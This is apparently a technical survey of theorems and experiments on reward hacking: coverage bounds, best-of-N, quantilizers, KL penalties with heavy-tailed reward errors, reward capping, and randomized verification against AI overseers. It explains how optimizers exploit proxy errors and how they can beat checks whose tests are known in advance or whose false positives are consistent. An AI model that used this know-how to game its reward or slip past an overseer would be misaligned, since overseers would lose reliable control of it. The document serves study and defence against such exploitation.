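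Fitting the learned reward makes its error small on average over the reference policy's outputs, but an optimizer can still find outputs where the error is large. The theorems in this section therefore give bounds on the loss that grow as the optimized policy moves further from the reference policy.

### The coverage bound

Let ρ(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and π(y) the probability that the optimized policy does. The *density ratio* L(y) = π(y)/ρ(y) is how many times more often the optimized policy produces y. If Δ(y) is the size of the reward model's error on y, then

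average of Δ under π = average of L × Δ under ρ.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Write s for the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Then

average error under π ≤ s × √(average of L² under ρ) = s × √(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (L − 1)² under ρ, which is zero when the two policies are identical. The last step holds because L averages 1 under ρ, so the average of L² is 1 + χ². This average is the *coverage coefficient* C, and a lower value means better coverage.

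In the earlier example, the learned reward has an error of 1 on one of 1,000 options and no error on the rest. If the reference policy chooses uniformly, s is √(1/1,000), or about 0.032. A policy that always picks the bad option has C = 1,000, so the bound is √(1/1,000) × √1,000 = 1, which equals the policy's actual error. No tighter bound could hold for every policy with the same s and C.

The argument behind the 2ε bound also applies here. If a policy's proxy value is at least as high as a target policy's, its true value can fall short of the target's by at most the sum of the two policies' values of s√C.

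The bound does not limit the loss from errors on outputs that the reference policy never produces. Those errors add nothing to s, however large they are, and a policy that produces such outputs has an infinite density ratio. Language models usually give every text positive probability, but this helps little when the probability is tiny. If a text has probability one in a trillion under the reference policy, a policy that always produces it has √C = 1,000,000.

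### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept output can be y only if at least one of the N draws is y, which happens with probability at most N × ρ(y). The density ratio and C are therefore both at most N, so the average error is at most s√N.

With s = 0.1 and N = 100, the bound is 1.0, which is useless if rewards run from 0 to 1. If ties never occur, C is exactly N²/(2N − 1), about half of N, and the bound falls to 0.71. By contrast, a uniform error of 0.1 would limit the loss to 0.2 for any N.

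The bound is fairly close to the actual loss in bad cases. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's outputs are worth 0 but score 1, while the rest are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. The root-mean-square error is again 0.1.

| Samples | Bound on average error | Chance of returning a worthless output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10% | 0.452 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 63% | 0.183 |
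| 1,000 | 3.16 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.001 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this means for the loss against a target policy with coverage coefficient C. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

C/N + s√N.

With more samples, the first term shrinks because good outputs become more likely to appear among them, and the second grows because faulty outputs do too. The best compromise is about (C/s)^(2/3) samples, with a loss of about (Cs²)^(1/3).

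The paper also proves matching lower bounds. For any N, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N loses about s^(2/3). When s is 0.001, the loss is about 0.01, ten times s. A separate lower bound applies to every method that can only draw samples from the reference policy and score them. If C is at least 16, then for each such method, some combination of true reward and reward model causes a loss of at least s√C/4, even with unlimited computing power.

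### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues close the gap between these two limits with an algorithm that they call inference-time pessimism. It approximates the policy that maximizes

average proxy score − β × χ²/2,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each output by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm works like this:

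1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Draw new outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
3. Return the first accepted output, or one more random draw if N outputs pass without an acceptance.

The density ratio can't rise much above 1/β when scores lie between 0 and 1. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate but don't push the policy further from the reference. When β = s/√C, the loss is at most a constant times s√C, which matches the lower bound for all such methods.

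In the example with 1% worthless outputs, the reference policy covers the good outputs almost perfectly, so the recommended β is about 0.1. With that β, the pessimistic policy returns a worthless output 6% of the time, however many samples it draws, and its average true value is 0.47. This is far better than best-of-100. It is slightly worse than the reference policy's 0.495 because the only information the reward model provides here is false.

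The designer needs to know s and C to choose β this way. Huang and colleagues instead report results for the β that performed best in their experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model made a small language model 5.6% less accurate than a single draw. Pessimism made it 0.9% more accurate, a change within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case.

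### Noise that protects privacy and limits exploitation

Randomness in the choice of output can also help protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. Someone who queries a system repeatedly may be able to work out whether a particular judgement was in the training data. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add random noise to each score before picking the highest, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probabilities of the outputs.

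With very many samples, their method produces each output with probability proportional to ρ(y) × e^(score/σ), where σ is the scale of the noise. This policy also maximizes the average score minus σ times the *KL divergence*, another measure of distance from the reference policy and the usual penalty in language model training. The loss is smallest when σ is about s/√C, and it then matches the general lower bound up to a constant. Privacy adds no loss if it requires no more noise than this. In their example, s is 0.35, C is 2 and one person's data can change a score by at most 0.1. The best σ is then about 0.25, which guarantees that removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2.

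This result needs stronger assumptions than the pessimistic algorithm does. The reward errors must follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, which rules out the heavy-tailed errors that can defeat a KL penalty. The designer must know C to find the best noise level. The number of samples must grow exponentially with the highest possible reward divided by σ. If the highest possible reward in the example is 5, the theorem requires over two billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

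Jain and colleagues also give a private version of inference-time pessimism that avoids the exponential sample requirement. Its loss is at most about √(C(s² + Rσ)), where R is the highest possible reward. Here the privacy noise does add to the loss.

### Quantilizers

A designer may know that the reference policy rarely causes harm but not know how accurate the proxy is. Jessica Taylor designed the *quantilizer* for such cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximize expected value. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

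Its density ratio is 1/q for actions in the top fraction and zero for the rest. For any harm that can't be negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference policy.

If one in 10,000 of the reference policy's actions causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most 1% of the time, even if the proxy ranks every disaster at the top. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound only guarantees a rate of at most 10%. Any policy with a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer must exceed a density ratio of 1/q somewhere. If the designer knows only the reference policy's average harm, the worst case is that all the harm lies where the ratio is highest.

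The guarantee applies to a single choice. An agent that makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than the reference policy would. To keep the factor at 10, the agent has to quantilize over whole plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further practical problems. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would estimate its expected harm. Lowering q seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer that builds a new agent also has no particular reason to make that agent a quantilizer.

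### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

For a policy that takes many steps, the *occupancy measure* replaces the probability of an output. It is the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The average reward per step is the reward averaged over this distribution, so the coverage bound applies unchanged.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends penalizing the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Language model training usually penalizes differences between the actions instead, which can miss a large change in behaviour. For example, a robot's reference policy might open a certain door once in 1,000 opportunities, while a new policy always opens it and then acts exactly as the reference policy would in the next room. The two policies differ in a single action, yet the new one spends nearly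 all its time in a room that the reference policy hardly ever visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, which counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Correlation is also a weaker requirement than a limit on the proxy's error in every state, which Laidlaw and colleagues reject because, in many realistic cases of hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A reward model that predicts well on new outputs from the reference policy should be r-correlated.

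*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) uses this definition to build an uncertainty set containing every reward function with correlation r to the proxy. Its max-min method looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set.

The worst case has a simple formula. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Any true reward in the set can then be written as

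r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z is a part that the proxy doesn't capture. It has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be the proxy gain, the optimized policy's average proxy reward. Cauchy-Schwarz limits how far the average of Z can fall. Part of the divergence χ² is needed just to produce the proxy gain, and only the remaining χ² − g² can push Z down. This gives their Theorem 1:

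true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 at a divergence of 2. At a divergence of 5 it is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The guaranteed gain reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if g is more than √(1 − r²) times √χ². The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6 for r = 0.8 and rises to 0.95 for r = 0.3, where the guarantee requires almost all of the policy's movement to go towards raising the proxy.

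Applied to best-of-N, the theorem shows how quickly a guarantee can disappear. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, the figures are:

| Samples | Proxy gain | Divergence | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.26 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −1.93 |

If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, best-of-100 would raise the true reward by 2.0. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell which one applies by measuring it.

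### How the max-min method performed

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments and compared it with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which maximizes the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². The policies control self-driving cars among human drivers, public health measures in a pandemic, treatment for diabetes, a robot that waters tomatoes, and a language model. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time.

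| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −28 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

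The worst cases are measured in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero. The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO earned less than the reference policy in the pandemic environment. ORPO earned more than the max-min policy in three environments, but it was tuned using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

However, every max-min worst case is negative, so the theorem did not guarantee any of these improvements. In traffic, the policy could have been 268 standard deviations worse than the reference without contradicting the theorem. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features has a smaller uncertainty set, and it raised the true reward to −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic.

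The results also depend heavily on r, which the designer has to guess. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case performance. This procedure doesn't estimate the actual correlation, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing r. In the traffic task they used r = 0.3, and training with r = 0.5 gave a true reward of −1,034, worse than the reference policy. In the tomato task, the true reward was 8.2 with r = 0.4 and 0.2 with r = 0.7.

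The theorem also requires the policy to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The true reward could be arbitrarily low outside them. The method estimates density ratios with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The tomato policy still spent about 0.001% of its time on actions missing from the reference sample, and the worst cases in the table exclude these actions.

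### The cost of staying close

A bound on the density ratio limits gains as well as losses. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-100 solves it at most once in 10,000, even with a perfect reward model. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the true gain is also at most √χ² standard deviations. These guarantees are therefore restrictive for a developer who wants a system to do things its predecessor almost never did.

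Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some such restriction is unavoidable if the proxy is fixed in advance. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy that depends only on outcomes. Let p be the agent's highest probability of bringing about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over possible environments. They prove that the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to keep the agent's average result above a safety threshold. D is the KL divergence between a coin whose chance of heads equals the threshold and one whose chance of heads roughly equals the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward. If the threshold is 0.5, that value is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits.

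The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Real preferences have far more structure, and reward models rely on that structure to generalize. The bit count is therefore a poor estimate of how much data a real system needs.

A second theorem supports constraining the agent. For any positive number of bits, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It doesn't quantify the improvement, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent also limits its value.

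### Stopping early

A designer can let the optimizer continue as long as the proxy is rising steeply enough, instead of limiting its distance from the reference policy. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats each reward function as a vector in the space of occupancy measures and assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ.

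Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the optimizer moves at angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true reward can't fall while φ + θ is below 90°. The optimizer should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its highest possible rate, which is half that rate when θ = 30°. If the rate of gain only declines, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the optimizer's path.

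The method has a bound on regret too. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the loss against the best policy is at most

(greatest distance between any two policies) − (distance moved) × cos θ.

With θ = 30°, an optimizer that covers 80% of the greatest distance before stopping loses at most 31% of that distance, while one that covers only 20% may lose 83%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of states. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The angle also depends on states that the reference policy never visits, so a high correlation on that policy's data does not establish how large the angle is.

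### Collecting new data as the policy moves

The coverage bound depends on the density ratio between the current policy and the policy that supplied the data, and a developer can change the latter by collecting new data. Suppose the developer wants to make some outputs a million times more common. With a single reward model whose root-mean-square error is s = 0.1, the bound on the average error is 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100. Alternatively, the developer could stop each time the density ratio reaches 10, collect judgements on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. Six rounds would reach the same factor of a million. If each refitted model also had a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound for the final policy would be 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32.

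Marklund and colleagues favour this kind of continual learning. They suggest that the designer comment on behaviour as it occurs, and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Karwowski and colleagues propose using their stopping condition to decide when to ask for more information about the true reward. Neither paper proves that such a process avoids catastrophe.

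The calculation above depends on the judges remaining accurate as the outputs change. If the optimized policy learns to produce errors that the judges can't detect, new judgements will miss them too, and the measured s will stay low while the true error grows. New data also arrives only after the policy has acted, which is too late if a single action can do irreversible damage.

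## Theorems on rare and very large reward errors

The coverage bound measures a policy's distance from the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence. Language model training usually penalizes the KL divergence instead, which barely increases when a rare output becomes much more common. If the reward model makes very large errors on such outputs, the penalty may do almost nothing to stop a policy from exploiting them.

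### The KL penalty

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio L over the optimized policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence is the average of L over the same outputs, minus 1. If a policy makes one output a million times more common but still produces it only once in 1,000 attempts, that output adds 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.014 to the KL divergence.

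Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train a language model on a learned reward, typically looks for the policy that maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is meant to limit exploitation of the reward model's errors. The training program can easily estimate it by subtracting, for each token (a word or part of a word), the log-probability under the reference policy from the log-probability under the new policy.

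As in Jain and colleagues' privacy method, the best policy, when one exists, multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(proxy reward/β), up to rescaling.

### Almost free reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. For any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

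Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an error, and the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above one million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy produces them once in 100,000 outputs, which is 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. Each of these errors adds over a million to the reward, so the average reward rises by at least 10. The actual rise is about 20, because errors above a million average two million. The KL cost is about

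10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁷) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015.

Using even rarer errors makes the same gain cheaper:

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | Rise in average reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 20 | 0.0000002 | 100 |

With the threshold at a billion, a policy that exceeds it once in a million outputs gains 2,000 for a KL of 0.00003.

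The average true value hardly changes. If the true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, no policy can shift its average by more than √(2 × KL), which is 0.017 in the third row. This limit applies to falls as well as rises, so the "catastrophe" here is an enormous proxy reward with no real improvement. But if the true value has a heavy lower tail, because rare outputs are disastrous, a policy can make the average true value very low with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

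Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some policy can give each finished text exactly the probability the construction requires.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. A process that learns only from its own samples would need about a trillion samples to encounter an error above a million. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to drive both the reward and the KL divergence to large values. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. Training can then raise the proxy reward by making the policy's exploits more extreme, which may lower its real quality.

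### Light tails and independent errors

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

The form of the best policy explains why. Its multiplier splits into two factors:

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β).

Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The true value therefore rises as much as it would if the developer had trained on V alone with the same β.

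For example, suppose the true value V and the error X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best policy raises the average true value by 1/β and the average error by 4/β. With β = 0.1, the proxy reward rises by 50, of which 10 is true value and 40 is error. The error makes the improvement smaller, since an accurate reward would have raised the true value by about 22 for the same KL divergence.

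Kwa and colleagues find a similar split for an optimizer that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the reference policy's average. This happens because an extremely high score then almost always comes from a large error, so it is almost no evidence of a high true value.

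### Tests of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

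They also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by only 0.02.

These tests found no sign of the catastrophic case, but they could easily have missed it. A sample of 16,000 reveals little about one-in-a-trillion events, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests also measured the reward and not its error. (Strictly speaking, a reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so it can't be heavy-tailed. What matters in practice is whether its scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide enough range.)

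Later measurements mostly agree that rewards are light-tailed on ordinary outputs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. In all nine cases of its broader check, the top fifth of the scores fitted a normal curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack a Skywork model with arbitrary token strings, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. A tail that looks light before training may therefore become heavier as the policy changes.

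Estimating tails is also error-prone. Zhou's *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) studied toxicity scores for language model outputs. A pilot with 2,000 prompts suggested a large difference in tail weight between two conditions, but the difference shrank by a factor of about 30 with 30,000 prompts. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale, where they looked light-tailed.

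### When errors depend on the true value

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. About one output in 200 scores above 5 because of an error, but only one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs therefore stays bounded. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors.)

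They suspect this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward fell under heavy optimization, even though open reward models look light-tailed.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak and strong forms of it by how well the proxy tracks the true value among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a benign form and redefine the other two by what happens to the average true value:

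| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not defined | Correlation falls to zero, but true value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation is near zero among top options | True value stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation is negative among top options | True value falls to its minimum |

The earlier and later definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and independent errors follow a power law, as in the 1/t² example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting harder at first raises the average true value, then lowers it back towards 0.5. They call this strong Goodhart because the correlation between the proxy and the true value turns negative. By the later definitions it is weak, since the average true value never approaches 0. If the true value also follows a power law, the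 highest proxy scores come mainly from whichever has the heavier tail, the true value or the error. When it is the true value, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide among the top options.

When the error depends on the true value, the damage can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse options. Options with a true value of −10 are about 22,000 times rarer than those near 0, but their chance of an error above x falls more slowly, roughly as 1/x^3.1 rather than 1/x^4. Ignoring constants, they become more common than the options near 0 at scores above about 60,000. At still higher scores, even worse options become the most common, and the average true value falls without limit. A test that checked only the average size of the error at each true value would not detect the problem.

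Dependence does less harm when the true value and the error are jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average true value among outputs with proxy scores above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is greater than b, which makes this fraction positive, so the result is benign Goodhart. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. But the proxy and the true value are then negatively correlated overall, and a designer could discover this from ordinary data.

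### A lighter tail that appears to do more harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi's most surprising result is a case in which errors with a lighter tail push the true value down faster. The true value G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors tend to be largest when G is close to zero. One way to generate them is

error = (1 + E/G)^(1/k),

where E is another exponential variable with mean 1. The chance of an error above x is then 1/x^k, so a larger k means a lighter tail.

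An error can exceed x only if E/G exceeds x^k − 1, so when k is larger, an error of the same size requires a smaller G. Among outputs with proxy scores above 100, the average true value is about 1/10,000 if k = 2 and about 1/100,000,000 if k = 4.

However, this comparison holds the proxy score fixed, and scores above 100 are 10,000 times rarer when k = 4. An optimizer with a fixed search budget is better described by the fraction of outputs it keeps. If it keeps the highest-scoring one in 100 million, the average true value is about one hundred-millionth for either k. The errors have the same order as E/G for either k, so changing k stretches the scores without changing which errors are largest. The example shows how much dependence can matter, but it doesn't show that a lighter tail lets an optimizer do more damage with the same amount of search.

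### Bounding the reward

An obvious remedy is to limit the reward that any output can receive. If the developer caps errors at 100 in the 1/t² example, the policy must reach the cap about 20% of the time to raise the average reward by about 20. This requires a KL divergence of about 1.3 instead of almost zero. If the proxy and the true value both lie between 0 and 1, neither average can change by more than √(KL/2).

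The cap has to apply to each output. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the *average* reward makes the problem worse. Once the average is near its cap, the policy can improve its total objective only by reducing the KL divergence, which favours rare and extreme errors.

Bounding the reward still leaves ordinary false positives in place. In an earlier example, 1% of the reference policy's outputs are worth 0 but score 1, and the rest are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. Every error is at most 1, but a KL-penalized optimizer can still do great damage:

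| Penalty strength β | Worthless outputs | Average true value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 4.6 |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

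Experiments with bounded scores show the same weakness. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled reward scores to between 0 and 1 and used them to choose among up to 1,024 answers. As the number of answers grew, accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions typically rose and then fell.

The shape of the bound matters too. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming the reward while training a small language model. They measured how often the AI model DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, after adjusting for length. With the raw reward, this win rate fell to 0.1%. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of the mean gave 0%, while an S-shaped curve centred on the score of a reference answer gave 70.8%. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens,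 so the policy gains little from pushing an already high score higher. Fu and colleagues found that the curve's main benefit was to delay the decline, which gave developers more time to stop training. It did little to improve the best result reached during training.

Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks, where profits really are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the reward, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward, so the system has no incentive to avoid the ruinous one in particular.

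Zhang and colleagues propose changing the penalty instead of the reward. They use *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. Its other members, such as log(1 + χ²), penalize high density ratios more heavily. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on such a divergence also limits the proxy gain, even for some heavy-tailed rewards, but their condition excludes power laws like the 1/t² example.

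They tested the idea by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order but makes the tail heavier. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. But they used the same β throughout, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The theorem also limits only the proxy gain, and a policy can lose true value without a large proxy gain.

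## Theorems on random checks, repeated queries and AI overseers

A fixed reward model makes the same errors every time, so a strong optimizer can find them. A checker can instead choose its test at random after the optimizer has committed to an output. The checker may still make mistakes, but the optimizer can't know in advance which bad outputs will pass.

A *verifier* is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. A *false positive* is a bad output that the verifier accepts.

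### Freivalds' check

Suppose a contractor multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal the product. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, describe a cheaper check that Freivalds published in 1979:

1. Draw a vector r of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
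2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two answers match.

Each step takes at most about n² operations, and a correct C always passes. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. C passes only if every row of D gives zero when multiplied by r. In the row that contains d, switching bit j of r from 0 to 1 changes the result by d, so at most one of the two values gives zero, whatever the other bits are. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

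The University of Washington's *CSE525* lecture notes explain that the random bits in each round are independent, so k rounds reduce the probability to at most 1/2ᵏ. After 20 rounds it is below one in a million. For n = 1,000, those 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the work.

The proof assumes nothing about the contractor's ability. A contractor who has unlimited computing power and knows the method still faces the same odds, provided they hand over C before the checker draws r. Repeated attempts do help the contractor. If they submit a million wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes 20 rounds is up to 61%. Using 40 rounds brings that chance back below one in a million.

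If the contractor learns r in advance, he can defeat the check. Wherever r has a 0, the corresponding column of C doesn't affect the result, so he can fill about half the columns with arbitrary numbers. Adding more rounds with fixed vectors doesn't solve the problem. Bennett and colleagues point out that fixed tests of this kind amount to linear equations in the n² entries of D. Twenty fixed vectors give only 20n equations, so for n above 20 some wrong product passes them all. Bennett and colleagues knew of no deterministic check as fast as Freivalds' for all matrices.

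Randomness alone does not make a check reliable. A checker that recomputes one random entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 product has a one-in-a-million chance of catching a single wrong entry. Christiano's prime-counting example had the same weakness. Freivalds' check works because it combines all the entries in each row, so it catches even a single wrong entry at least half the time.

### An overseer that is wrong 1% of the time

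Suppose an AI overseer accepts 1% of bad outputs and always gives the same verdict on the same output, so repeating a check doesn't catch its mistakes. An optimizer that submits bad outputs at random needs about 100 attempts to find one that passes, and can then reuse it forever.

If the overseer instead had an independent 1% chance of a mistake each time it looked at any bad output, requiring three approvals would cut the pass rate for bad outputs to one in a million. The two overseers would score the same on a standard test. A real AI model may fall in between, with answers that vary between runs but some bad outputs that fool it 90% of the time. Those outputs would still get all three approvals 73% of the time.

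### Soundness

Complexity theorists study such checks as *interactive proofs*. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define these as protocols in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.

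*Statistical* soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power, while *computational* soundness holds only against polynomial-time provers and so relies on some problems being too hard for them.

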